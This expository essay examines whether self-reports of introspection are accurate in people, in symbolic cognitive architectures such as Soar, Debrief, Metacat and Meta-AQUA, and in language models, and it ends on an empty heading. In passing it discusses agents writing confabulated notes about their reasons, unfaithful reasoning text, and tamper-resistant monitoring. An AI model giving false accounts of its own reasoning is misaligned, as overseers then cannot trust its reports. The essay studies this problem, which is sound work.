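# Self-Reported Introspection in Language Models and Cognitive Architectures

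## What an introspective report is and how it can go wrong

Introspection is a way of learning about one's own mind from the inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) limits the term to mental states that are happening now or have only just passed. It also excludes what people learn about themselves by methods they would use on anyone else. Someone who sees an angry face in the mirror and concludes "I must be angry" has not introspected. Psychologists have disputed for more than a century how much people can learn through introspection, and the dispute now extends to machines. Large language models, which produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time, readily talk about what they were thinking. Some cognitive architectures, which are programs that model a mind with explicit rules and memory stores, also do this, though more rigidly. A self-report is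 a system's statement, in words or numbers, about its own present or recent internal state. The question is whether such reports accurately describe what happened inside the system.

Suppose someone asks a language model to think of a sport without naming it, and the model writes "Ready." When asked which sport it was thinking of, the model writes "Tennis." The answer is plausible, but nothing in the transcript shows whether tennis played any part in the model's processing when it wrote "Ready."

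### Reading, inferring and making it up

One possibility is that the model's earlier processing represented tennis, and that this representation persisted and caused the later answer. If the model had settled on golf, it would have said "golf." This would be introspection in the sense that matters for machines, because the internal state causes the report through the model's own internal processing.

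The model might instead have inferred the answer. Suppose it had meanwhile written a sentence about the weather that mentioned strawberries and a grass court. When asked, it could work out "tennis" from that sentence, as any reader of the transcript could. People do this too. The psychologist Daryl Bem held that people learn much of what they know about their own attitudes by watching their own behaviour. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a man may learn that he likes Thai food by noticing that he keeps driving across town to get it. Bem limited the claim considerably, to cases in which the internal cues are weak or ambiguous.

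The model may also never have thought of a sport. When asked to name one, it picks a common sport such as tennis on the spot and presents the choice as a memory. This is confabulation, a plausible account of one's own mind that does not come from the state it describes. A confabulated answer can still be correct. If a model asked to think of a sport nearly always chooses tennis, then a guess of "tennis" will nearly always match, and a high score on the naming question would be little evidence of introspection.

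Some statements become true by being made, as when a person silently says "I am now saying to myself the word..." and only then decides how to finish. Many philosophers who discuss such statements don't call them introspection, because there was no earlier state to detect. The question about the sport was in the past tense and was about what the model had in mind before answering, so a choice made while answering cannot even make the report true.

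### What people can and cannot report

The evidence on people is older and larger than the evidence on machines, and it supplies most of the distinctions that the machine experiments rely on. In the late nineteenth century, psychologists' main method was trained self-observation. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Introspection*, the method could not settle questions such as whether thought can occur without any sensory image, because each camp could cite only its own introspection against the other's. By the 1920s the field had given the method up. Researchers today treat self-reports as data that need explaining. When a report conflicts with the best model built from behaviour and brain measurements, they accept the model and ask why the report was wrong.

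*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) began the modern argument by proposing that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. In this account, people who are asked why they did something rely on their theories about what usually causes what, and name a cause that seems plausible.

One of their experiments comes close to the sport case, because it concerns an item that simply comes to mind. They had 81 male psychology students memorise a list of word pairs, some of which were chosen to prompt a particular answer later. "Ocean-moon," for example, was meant to make the students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight of these pairs worked, and on average they doubled the frequency of the target answer, from 10% to 20%. The experimenters then immediately asked the students why they had given each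 answer. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

When the experimenters asked whether the word pairs might have had an effect, about a third of the students said they might have. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even these students were aware of an influence. For each target word, they divided the number of students who claimed an influence by an estimate of the number the pair had really influenced. The ratios ran from 0, where no student noticed a real effect, to 244%, where far more students claimed an effect than could have experienced one.

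The students knew that they had said "Tide," and they remembered the ocean and the moon, but they could not report the link between those words and their answer. Nisbett and Wilson make roughly this distinction. They accept that people have a great deal of private knowledge about the contents of their minds, including what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan, but deny that people have access to the processes that produce those contents. Most people can give their mother's maiden name at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can only say that it came to them. In the sport case, "tennis" would be content, while why the system chose tennis over golf is a question about process. A system might truthfully report that it chose tennis and still confabulate when asked why.

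In their best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied it, often with a worried glance.

A less famous experiment by Nisbett and Bellows is more damaging to introspection because it compares people's self-reports with outsiders' guesses. Women read a long job application in which the experimenters had varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings.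 The readers' reports and the outsiders' guesses correlated at between .77 and .99. On intelligence, where people share clear cultural views about what should count, both groups were highly accurate, with readers' reports correlating .94 with the true effects and outsiders' guesses .98. On the other three qualities, the readers' reports were inaccurate, correlating −.31, .14 and .11 with the true effects.

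Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than what an observer could produce from a general description of the situation. The same standard seems right for machines. A system has privileged access when it can use information about its own state that an outside observer with the same text cannot. A report that any outsider could have written is no evidence of such access.

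The case has weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong (though they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects'). Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A word pair may have been only one of several causes, so a student who credited his mother's laundry habits was not necessarily wrong. And the studies do not show that people could never report such processes, for instance if someone interrupted them at the right moment or coached them beforehand. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a deeper objection to the stocking case, which is that the psychological causes of a decision differ from the process of deciding, and that a shopper explaining a choice is reasoning or looking back, not introspecting. This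 objection considerably narrows what the studies show about introspection, but it does little to make the reports more credible, since the people who gave them presumably thought they were describing their own minds.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied with a theory of when reports can be trusted. People can reliably report what they are attending to because it is held in short-term memory. Errors arise when a question asks about something that never entered short-term memory, so the person has to infer an answer instead of remembering one. On this account, the students in the detergent experiment could not recall the influence of "ocean-moon" on "Tide" because they had never attended to it.

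In this theory, reports also differ in how much work it takes to put a thought into words. Saying aloud a thought that is already verbal takes almost none. Describing a mental image requires translating it into words. Reporting only thoughts of one kind, as when a driver must call out every hazard, also requires checking which thoughts qualify, and explaining one's motives usually requires inference. Delay makes reports less reliable because memory of any single episode fades. Steps practised often enough become automatic and leave little to report.

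Ericsson and Simon note that the form of the question also matters. Suppose an experimenter asks someone who has solved a puzzle whether they used subgoals. A "yes" is weak evidence, because the person could easily say it without consulting any memory of the solution. If they immediately name particular subgoals that fit the other evidence about how they solved the puzzle, the answer is hard to explain unless they remembered the steps. Similarly, if a model is asked whether it was thinking of a sport, "Yes, I was thinking of one" is almost no evidence of introspection. "Tennis" is stronger evidence, and an unlikely answer such as "curling" would be stronger still if something inside the model could confirm it.

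Later work qualified the theory. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, compared different kinds of report on four dissimilar tasks. Thinking aloud generally slowed people down, and it changed their accuracy on two of the tasks, simple addition and a choice between gambles. Reports given afterwards showed substantial forgetting or fabrication on all four.

A process that runs in short-term memory just before the report is a middle case between contents and causes. Reyes and Sackur (2018), in *Introspection during short-term memory scanning*, tested whether people can report on such a process. Participants watched six consonants appear one after another, half a second each, then saw two letters from the list and chose the one that had come later. Earlier research suggests that people do this by stepping through the remembered list item by item until they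 reach the target, which takes longer the further the target is from the end. After each choice, participants marked on a scale from "no item" to "all items" how many letters they had scanned. A second task used the same kind of list but asked only which of two letters had been in it. For that task, the prevailing but disputed view is that people access all the items in memory in parallel, without stepping through them.

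If people can observe their own scanning, their estimates should depend on the target's position when they judge order but not when they recognise a letter. The results mostly fit this prediction. Among 18 people judging order, estimates fell as the target came closer to the end of the list. Among 22 people recognising letters, estimates did not vary reliably with position in lists of four or six once Reyes and Sackur excluded the final letter, which is probably still in the focus of attention and needs no search. Some effect of position remained in lists of eight. The same contrast appeared in a third experiment, in which 13 people did both tasks, mixed from trial to trial, with six-letter lists.

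Participants may have judged how many letters they scanned from how long they took to answer. That would be inference from behaviour, which an observer with a stopwatch could do just as well. In the first experiment, response time accounted for 68% of the effect of position on the estimates, leaving 32% unexplained. The third experiment gives a better reason to think that participants were not relying on time alone. When they were recognising letters, they still responded faster to later targets, but their estimates did not change with the target's position. If they had simply converted elapsed time into a number of letters, their estimates should have changed too.

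This result is not decisive, because performance varied less with position in the recognition task, and with 13 participants a slight slope in the estimates could easily have gone undetected. Reyes and Sackur also concede that the estimates might reflect confidence or how difficult the task felt, and they suggest that only a neural marker of the scanning could settle the matter. Still, the study suggests that it is too strong to say people have no access to their mental processes, and it shows how one report can draw on several sources. A language model that reports "Tennis" might likewise be drawing partly on a stored state and partly on a guess.

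### The parts of a transformer

A researcher with access to a language model's network can record every number it computes and change those numbers to see what happens. Experimenters studying people must instead infer the inner process from timing and errors.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The network processes each token in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token, called an activation. Researchers can often find a direction among these vectors that represents a concept such as "bread."

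Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. In the earliest layers, it encodes little beyond the identity of the current token. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts it into logits, which are scores for each possible next token. The software then selects a token based on those scores, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

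Attention lets one position draw information from earlier positions. To avoid recomputation, the software stores what attention needs from each earlier token: "keys" that later tokens match against and "values" that they copy from. These stored vectors are the cached activations, or KV cache.

Language models are trained in two broad stages. First, a model learns to predict the next token over a huge body of text, which produces a base model that continues any document it receives. Post-training then gives it the character of an assistant that answers questions, which can change how readily it describes its own states.

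The model's state when it wrote "Ready" can affect the later answer through the visible text, which an outsider can also read, and through the cached activations, which don't appear in the transcript. A model needs the cache to read its earlier state, but it could infer the sport from its own wording using the text alone.

### Four criteria for an introspective report

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) turns these distinctions into conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Other researchers define machine introspection differently, some by whether an outsider could describe the model's state equally well, but Lindsey's conditions are the most useful for sorting experiments. The conditions are functional, meaning that they concern what causes a report and what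 information it carries. A system could meet all of them without this showing whether it feels anything, and Lindsey says that the experiments do not directly address subjective experience.

An introspective report must be accurate. A model can get this wrong by claiming to know a fact it doesn't know or by denying knowledge it has.

It must also be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description. Lindsey's example of an ungrounded report is a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because training taught it to, without inspecting its own architecture. A lucky guess of "tennis" is also ungrounded. The accurate reports about the job applicant's intelligence seem to be ungrounded too, if Nisbett and Wilson are right that the readers were repeating their culture's beliefs about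 intelligence.

Internality requires that the causal path from state to description stay inside the network and not pass through words the model has already produced. For example, a model may infer from its odd recent replies that it has been jailbroken, meaning that a prompt has got it to break its own rules. That inference may be correct and useful, but it fails the requirement because anyone reading the conversation could have made it. Inferring "tennis" from the strawberries and the grass court fails for the same reason.

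Lindsey's remaining condition, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. A researcher could ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it toward the word "love." The model begins "I am thinking about" and then, because of the stimulation, writes "love." The report is accurate, and it depends on the stimulated state through a process inside the network. Yet the model may have registered nothing about itself until it wrote the word. Lindsey therefore requires a second-order representation, one that represents the state as a state (something like "a thought about love" rather than just a tendency to write "love") and exists before or during the report. Without it, the report is what Lindsey calls a direct translation of the state into language.

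The sport question has this problem. Even if a tennis-like activation survives in the cache and produces the answer "Tennis," the model may only be outputting a word that is already active when the grammar calls for a sport. Whether that counts as introspection depends on how much weight one gives the metacognitive condition. Readers who care mainly about whether self-reports carry true information from inside the system can do without the condition, but those who want the system to have noticed its own thought need it.

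Lindsey did not demonstrate such representations directly, and counts this as an important limitation. In the indirect test, the experimenter plants a concept in the model's activations (a method called concept injection), then asks whether the model detects an injected thought. Pushing the model toward the word "love" does not by itself make it answer "yes", so a model that answers "yes" when a concept has been injected and "no" otherwise must have detected something about its own state, even if only that the state was unusual for the context.

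## Cognitive architectures that record and report their own reasoning

Lindsey had to look for second-order representations indirectly because language models have no place designed to hold them. The programmer of a cognitive architecture can build such a place in. A cognitive architecture uses the same machinery for perceiving, remembering, reasoning and choosing actions across many tasks. It typically holds facts about the current situation in a working memory and applies if-then rules to them. Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is among the best known. Since the facts and rules are explicit symbols, such a program can copy them as it runs into a record, often called a reasoning trace, and read it back later.

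Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) searched sixteen databases for *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* and found 36 architectures that record their own processing and when it happened, so that they can go back to a particular episode. Records of outside events alone did not qualify, nor did confidence scores with no time attached.

### From a logged step to a report

One of the review's examples is a household robot that plans to wash the laundry and hang it outside because the forecast is sunny. As it plans, the robot logs an event with the forecast as input and the schedule as output. It stores the event in episodic memory, which holds particular past occasions rather than general facts. When the forecast changes to rain, the robot uses the outdated forecast as a cue to retrieve the decision that relied on it. It re-examines that decision and leaves unrelated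 plans alone. It then repairs the plan by choosing a new laundry day or, if someone asks, reports why the plan changed.

Architectures differ greatly at each of these steps. Soar can save a snapshot of its working memory on every processing cycle, while others log only a few important events. About 56% of the architectures keep purely symbolic records, such as "inferred X from Y," about 22% attach numbers to the symbols, and one stores only numerical states and rewards. Besides inputs and outputs, a logged event may include the goals being pursued, the arguments for a choice, a confidence level, an emotion or a measure of arousal. Soar retrieves the most recent episode that matches a set of working-memory items, and can then step forwards or backwards from it. Other architectures retrieve episodes that resemble the present one.

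Nolte and colleagues divide the re-examination into five phases: the system builds a model of its earlier thinking from the record, looks for faults, traces their causes, chooses a remedy and carries it out. Some architectures re-examine their reasoning to avoid repeating approaches that failed. One simulates how four- and five-year-olds discover better ways of adding, and checks its records to see whether a variation on a method saved effort. Several are meant to explain their answers to people.

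There is little evidence that any of this works. Developers ran the same system with and without its memory of its own thinking, and compared the results in numbers, for only about 17% of the architectures. A tutoring program found valid teaching resources 98% of the time with the memory and 71% without it. In ACT-R, another long-running architecture, learning from remembered episodes generally made performance on one problem-solving task worse, and helped only when the experimenters randomised or shrank the problem. Nobody had compared two architectures with each other, and no shared benchmark exists. Nearly all the tests took place in tiny worlds, and the only experiment with a physical robot had it play games about as simple as tic-tac-toe. The comparisons also measured only how well a system did its job, which a record can improve even if the system still gives a false account of its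 reasons.

### A simulated pilot explains a decision

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a system built to report an agent's reasoning. Debrief works inside TacAir-Soar, a Soar program that flies a simulated fighter aircraft. The armed forces wanted simulated pilots that behave as people would. Watching a simulated pilot was not enough to tell whether it did, because its actions depended on its changing goals and its interpretation of the situation.

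In Johnson's example, the pilot is on patrol when an unknown aircraft, a "bogey," appears on its radar. A surveillance aircraft confirms that the bogey is hostile. The pilot closes in, destroys it with a missile and resumes the patrol. Afterwards a user reads Debrief's summary of the mission, selects the line "I started using my weapons," and asks why.

Debrief's answer depends on what it stored during the flight. Before the flight, a developer listed the working-memory attributes that matter for explanation and marked the operators (the steps Soar chooses between) that users may ask about. Whenever the pilot applies a marked operator, Debrief adds the event to a list and notes every attribute value that has changed since the last recorded event. It stores these changes as new rules, which Soar calls chunks. A typical flight produces several hundred chunks, while a full transcript would have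 to cover more than 6,000 rule firings.

To recall the moment, Debrief proposes values for each attribute, and the chunks identify the value that accompanied the event. Debrief assembles these values into a copy of the pilot's working memory at that moment. It then disconnects the copy from the flight simulator and runs the pilot's decision procedure on it. If the pilot again chooses to use its weapons, the recalled situation is good enough to experiment on.

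Debrief removes attributes from the copy one at a time and reruns the decision. If the pilot chooses a different operator, the missing attribute must have mattered. If that attribute is an object with its own attributes, Debrief tests those in the same way. The weapons decision took seven simulations of altered situations, two to establish that the bogey mattered and five to find out which of its attributes did. So few were needed because Soar learns from each simulation. After the first run, it forms a chunk listing the conditions that led to the choice, including that the bogey is known to be hostile, that it is the primary threat and that the rules of engagement permit an attack. As long as all those conditions hold, Debrief can predict the choice without a simulation, so it runs simulations only for changes that might matter.

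The printed explanation begins "I started using my weapons because the intercept geometry was selected," meaning that the pilot had already chosen its path to the bogey, and then lists the other factors. It also states that under slightly different conditions the pilot might have flown toward the bogey to reduce the distance. The user can then ask why the pilot believed that the rules of engagement permitted an attack. Debrief finds the nearest earlier state in which the belief arose and the operator responsible. It answers that the bogey was known to be hostile, that the pilot had identified it electronically, and that the surveillance aircraft had confirmed the identification.

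Nisbett and Wilson's students could not report the link between "ocean-moon" and "Tide." Debrief cannot observe such links either, because Soar deliberately prevents programs from inspecting their own rules, a restriction Johnson compares to the difficulty people have in introspecting on their memory. But while the students fell back on a theory of why people choose detergents, Debrief reruns the decision to test what changes it. It reports the pilot's past beliefs from memory, and their influence from an experiment on the mechanism that made the decision. This seems to me close enough to introspection to be called that, even though identifying the influence involves inference.

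The method can still produce false reports. Debrief saves the state only after the pilot has selected an operator, by which time the operator may already have altered it. If the replay fails to reproduce the decision, Debrief also recalls the preceding state and searches for a mixture of the two in which the pilot would make the same choice. That mixture may not match the situation the pilot was in. Debrief may also miss reasons that depend on an absence, such as firing partly because no friendly aircraft was nearby, unless the developer has represented the absence explicitly, for example with the value "unknown." Removing one factor at a time has a further flaw that Johnson does not discuss. If either of two facts would have been enough for the decision, removing only one changes nothing, so Debrief will classify both as irrelevant.

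Johnson had US Naval Reserve fighter pilots try the system, and they found the explanations very helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour and gaining confidence in it. They often questioned the beliefs mentioned in an explanation, so Johnson added the ability to explain beliefs. This is good evidence that the explanations were useful but weaker evidence that they were correct, because an expert can more easily tell whether a reason is sensible than whether the program acted on it.

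### Noticing a rut and diagnosing a mistake

Metacat keeps a much sparser record than Debrief and uses it while still working on the problem. Marshall (2002) built it to fix a defect in an earlier program, Copycat, which solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to?" Copycat usually tries to replace z with the next letter, but its alphabet has no letter after z. Because it keeps no record of what it has tried, it may repeat this attempt thirty or forty times before it finds another approach by chance.

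Both programs solve puzzles using codelets, small procedures that each make a minor, partly random change. Metacat adds a Temporal Trace, which records only the main events of a run, such as forming a rule, reaching an answer or hitting a dead end (a "snag"). One run on the xyz puzzle used 1,558 codelets, but the trace recorded only twelve events. With each event, Metacat stores the ideas that were most active at the time. Some codelets search the trace for repetition, much as others search the letters for patterns. If several snags involve the same ideas, a codelet can temporarily suppress those ideas, which pushes the program toward a different reading of the puzzle.

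Marshall's longest example shows both the use and the limits of this self-monitoring. Metacat must apply the change from eqe to qeq to the string abbbc. It forms two rules, one of which swaps the letters, which makes no sense for a string with three different letters. The other specifies the replacement for each position and would give the answer qeeeq. Metacat selects the first rule because it is more abstract, and fails with it repeatedly for about 3,000 steps. A codelet then detects the recurring snags and suppresses one of the ideas behind them. This fails, as do two further attempts at suppression. A codelet detects the series of failed attempts, and Metacat prints "this is getting boring, I can't think of anything else to try" and stops.

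Part of this message is a sound self-report, because the trace contained repeated attempts without progress and the program would not have printed the message without them. The rest goes beyond the trace. "Boring" corresponds only to a count of similar events and a measure of progress. Metacat had also formed a rule earlier that would have solved the puzzle, so "I can't think of anything else", taken literally, would mislead a user about what the program had come up with.

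Meta-AQUA, by contrast, tries to explain why its reasoning failed. The program, described in *Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999), reads simple computer-generated stories and explains surprising events in them. It records how it reached each explanation in a trace: what prompted each step, why it chose a method, and the result. A separate library of general failure patterns contains possible reasons for reasoning failures. When an explanation turns out wrong, Meta-AQUA uses the type of failure to retrieve a pattern, then tries to fit it to the trace.

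In one story, a police dog barks at a vase. Meta-AQUA starts with the knowledge that dogs bark at living things that threaten them, so it hypothesises that the vase somehow threatened the dog. The story later states that the dog barked because it detected marijuana in the vase. Meta-AQUA matches this error to a pattern in which a system applies a familiar explanation to a new kind of situation that it does not suit, and derives learning goals from this diagnosis. It widens its concept of barking to include barking at any physical object, generalises the new explanation, and files the threat explanation under living things and the drug explanation under containers. When a dog barks at a refrigerator in a later story, the program predicts contraband before the story mentions any.

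In the next example, a dog barks at a rug with marijuana hidden beneath it. A rug is neither alive nor a container, so Meta-AQUA retrieves no explanation for the barking. When the story supplies one, the program examines its trace and finds an unsuccessful memory search. The trace would look the same whether memory held no explanation or held one that the search missed. Meta-AQUA at first treats the explanation as new and sets out to learn it. When it goes to store the result, it finds the similar explanation from the vase story and changes its goal from acquiring knowledge to reorganising it. It merges the two and files the result under "hiding places." The trace recorded the failed search accurately, but the program misdiagnosed the failure at first and corrected the diagnosis only after another search of memory.

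Cox and Ram tested whether setting explicit learning goals helps. They ran the same stories through the full system, a version that diagnosed failures in the same way but applied its repairs in random order, and a version that did not learn. The program earned a point for raising a question about a story, another for giving any answer and a third if the researcher judged the answer correct. In one run of 24 stories, the full system scored 91 points with 25 correct answers, the random-order version 60 with 7, and the version without learning 46 with 1. This run had the most interactions between repairs, so it probably favoured planning them. Because both learning versions used the same diagnoses, the difference between their scores shows the value of ordering repairs well but not how often the diagnoses were right.

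### Whether such reports are true by construction

A system with a built-in log can still confabulate, but the log is a real advantage. The code writes an entry when a rule fires, so the entry depends on the event (grounding), the path between them stays inside the program (internality), and the entry explicitly represents the event as part of the system's own reasoning (the metacognitive condition). These conditions are hard to establish for a language model. I would trust a Soar agent's record of which operator it applied over most human recollections of the same kind.

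But this assurance covers only what the architecture logs. Soar's episodic memory leaves out mental imagery and its own retrievals because including them would make episodes extremely large. An agent that relied on this memory could report what it did after recalling an earlier episode but have no record of the recall, so the gap would not be evidence that no recall took place. Metacat logs only events above a threshold of importance, and Nolte and colleagues found little information on how it sets that threshold. However, a security-minded architecture by Kennedy and Sloman can detect some missing events. It learns which events normally occur in every cycle and treats a missing one as a sign that a rule has been damaged.

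Readers can also misinterpret the names in a log. Meta-AQUA labels its steps "Infer" and "Memory Retrieval," everyday psychological terms that its designers gave to particular software functions. The program may have run exactly the function listed, but the name can lead a reader to imagine a richer process. The CRAM architecture explicitly treats the classification of an event as decision-making as one observer's interpretation. Raw traces are often hard even for experts to follow, so a system that explains itself to users has to select and reword entries, which can turn a true entry into a misleading sentence.

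Someone could also tamper with the record. Kennedy held that the monitoring process must be unalterable, and that the part of the system under observation should not influence the traces it leaves. Language models that keep written notes on their own reasoning fall far short of this standard, because the same model does the reasoning and writes the notes.

### Language-model agents with a text memory

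In a language-model agent, software runs a language model repeatedly on a task, carries out the actions the model requests and feeds the results back as text. Many agents have a text memory, which may hold past messages, notes the model has written and records of its actions. When a later request resembles a stored passage, the software retrieves the passage and adds it to the model's input. From the outside, this looks like the same loop of logging, storage, retrieval and report found in cognitive architectures.

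Suppose such an agent books a hotel and writes in its notes, "Chose the Harbour because it is close to the station." A week later, the user asks why it chose the Harbour. The software finds the note, and the model answers that the hotel is close to the station. This answer reports the note accurately, but the network also generated the note, either after the choice or alongside it. If the model chose the Harbour because it came first in the search results, much as shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study tended to choose the right-most stockings because of their position, the note could have been a confabulation when it was written, and the later answer would repeat it.

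A memory that consists of sentences can record a system's reasoning. NARS, one of the architectures in the review, keeps its trace as a series of sentences in the formal language it uses to represent knowledge, and it reasons with those sentences. A language model computes with activations, and the text it writes does not record the computation that produced each word.

The same difficulty affects the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. This text can influence the answer, since every later word can depend on it, and Nolte and colleagues allow that it could be seen as a model thinking about its own thinking and steering it. They also report the opposite view of the AI researcher Kambhampati, who points out that these texts are often not valid traces of any algorithm and prefers to treat them as additions to the prompt that help the model reach an answer. The dispute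 hardly matters for performance, as the reviewers note, but it matters a great deal for explanation, because a text can improve the answer and still misdescribe how the model arrived at it.

Some entries in a text memory are much more dependable. If the software itself logs that the agent searched for hotels at 10:02 and booked one at 10:05, the agent can later report those actions as reliably as Soar reports its operators. Developers could also use Debrief's method by saving the whole prompt, deleting one item at a time and rerunning the choice often enough to average out the randomness. This might well show that the order of the search results mattered. But it would vary only the text the model received, whereas Debrief varies the pilot's own assessments of its situation.

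An agent that answers from its notes therefore has no privileged access to its earlier thinking. Anyone with the same file could give the same answer, and if someone changed "station" to "price" in the note, the agent would probably report that price was the reason for its choice. The file does not contain the activations behind the original choice. Within a single conversation, though, the software usually keeps part of the model's earlier computation as cached activations.

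## What a language model keeps of its earlier thinking

A common objection to machine introspection is that a language model has no past thoughts to report. On this view, the model keeps only the text after each token and starts again, so when someone asks which sport it had in mind, it can only read the transcript as a stranger would and make up an answer.

Kind (2025), in *Raising the Bar for LLM Introspection*, adds that anyone can replace the model's earlier text. In Kind's example, a user asks a model to write a sentence about elephants and then use it to judge whether the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token, is high or low. Suppose the temperature is high, but someone else has written all of the reply except its last word, including a dull sentence about elephants and the remark that dullness suggests a low temperature. The model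 wrongly finishes with "LOW." It would have judged another model's sentence in the same way, so such a self-report cannot distinguish the model's own state from another's.

Kind is right about reports that rest on the text. But a model can also draw on its cached activations.

### What passes from one token to the next

Each layer caches its own keys and values. For each new token, the model computes a query at that layer and copies most from the values whose keys match it best. If the model represented tennis in a middle layer while writing "Ready," it can retrieve that representation at the same layer when processing a later token and use it in the layers above, even though the word "tennis" appears nowhere in the transcript.

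A language model loses some of its earlier computation. A later token can attend to an earlier one only at the same layer, so when a result forms near the top of the network, later tokens have few layers left to process it. No later step uses the last layer's output, because only the chosen token goes back into the model. The middle layers may have stored a rough version of the prediction, but the model keeps no record of the random draw that selected the token, apart from the token itself.

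The model can rebuild everything in the cache, because with fixed weights its activations depend only on the text so far. If the software deletes the cache and later feeds the whole transcript back into the same model, the model computes the same activations again, apart from rounding. Reopening a saved conversation the next day therefore restores the model's state at "Ready" along with the word. A different model that receives the transcript computes its own activations. It may lean towards golf where the original leaned towards tennis, and it cannot determine which way the original leaned.

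The loss is more serious when the model gets back an incomplete transcript. Chat services usually discard a model's written reasoning between turns. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) give an example in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. In November 2025, they asked Google's Gemini 3 to think of a secret word, and a summary of its reasoning showed that it had chosen GALAXY. When they asked whether the word contained an A, the new reasoning gave the word as JUNGLE, and the model said there was no A.

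### Numbers that the model never wrote down

A model might also make a choice without writing it anywhere, even in its reasoning. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and keep it to themselves. After a stock reply confirming that the model had thought of a number, they asked whether it was one particular number. They ran 200 separate conversations for each number from 1 to 10.

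An honest player who has picked a number says yes to that number and to no other. The chances of a yes to each of the ten questions must therefore add up to 1, whatever the player's habits:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

A player who always picks seven adds 1 to the total at seven, and a player with no favourite adds 0.1 at each of the ten numbers. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05. These models answered that they had a number in mind, then answered no for nearly every possible number. Reasoning models did not reliably do better. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.64.

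A total near 1 is weak evidence by itself. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, saying yes to seven in 60.5% of conversations, to six in 20% and to eight in 12.5%. But its total rose to 2.18 when the range ended at 3 and fell to 0.08 when the range ended at 20. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models were estimating how likely a guess was to be right, with the same bias towards seven that people have.

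The totals near zero show that the answers did not follow a stored number. They don't quite rule one out, because a model strongly biased towards answering "No" would say "No" when asked about seven even if its activations favoured seven.

Huang and colleagues' longer game is harder to interpret. GPT-4o had to think of an object and say whether it was heavier, longer or harder than various others. On average it contradicted itself after about 75 questions. Even when the experimenters told it the object and gave it the correct rankings, it answered all 250 questions without a contradiction in only 27.5% of games. Making the comparisons evidently caused much of the trouble.

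In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's supposed secret choice stayed the same throughout a conversation. They gave a model ten numbers, told it to select one secretly, and had a second model question it. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked, only in the copy, which number the model had selected. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns, and on 23% when the options were named things instead of numbers. Nearly every conversation contained at least one change, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. Luo and colleagues interpret this as drift in the model's internal belief.

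Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that there was no belief to drift. The test question is new text, and the answer shows only what the model favours after reading it. Shkolnikov showed two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE." At that point every run had the same transcript and so the same internal state. When asked afterwards, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. The same state could not have contained option three in one run and option eight in another, so the difference must have arisen when the software sampled the answer. This argument applies to any standard transformer, however capable.

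When Shkolnikov instead wrote a secret choice into the context, both models assigned it about 99.9% probability when asked, and the drift almost disappeared. In about 99% of cases, the models also kept to a choice they had sampled themselves once it was part of the history. When a model had produced a choice without first giving a reason, it explained the choice with reasons that fit. When Shkolnikov supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, the model reported the supplied reason.

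Baldelli and colleagues offer a proof that a model working only from the public conversation cannot play Hangman properly. Suppose the board shows six letters ending in T, the secret could be "planet" or "basket," and the player guesses N. The right reply is yes for "planet" and no for "basket." The conversation is the same in both cases, so the model is equally likely to say yes in each and cannot be reliably right in both.

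The cache does not solve the problem, because the text determines what it contains. But the proof assumes that the secret could differ while the text stayed the same. A model that always chose "planet" after a given opening could choose it again on every turn and stay consistent. Some models do favour certain words, but apparently too weakly for this to be reliable. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B revealed "planet" more often than any other word, yet without private notes it was consistent in only 12% of 50 games. A game counted as consistent if the model confirmed the word it revealed and rejected the other words that fitted the board. Consistency rose to 98% when a separate step saved the secret in a private text memory after each turn.

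A language model therefore keeps no silent random choice, because it never made one, but it can keep a tendency that follows from the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that post-training makes such tendencies much stronger. They sampled 50 replies to each of eight open-ended requests, including one to think of a sport and explain why it is interesting. In every case, the post-trained model's replies clustered on fewer topics than the base model's. A model that outputs "Tennis" may therefore have had a tendency towards tennis since it processed the question. Lindsey had earlier tested the separate question of whether a model uses such a tendency when it reports on itself.

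### Putting a word in the model's mouth

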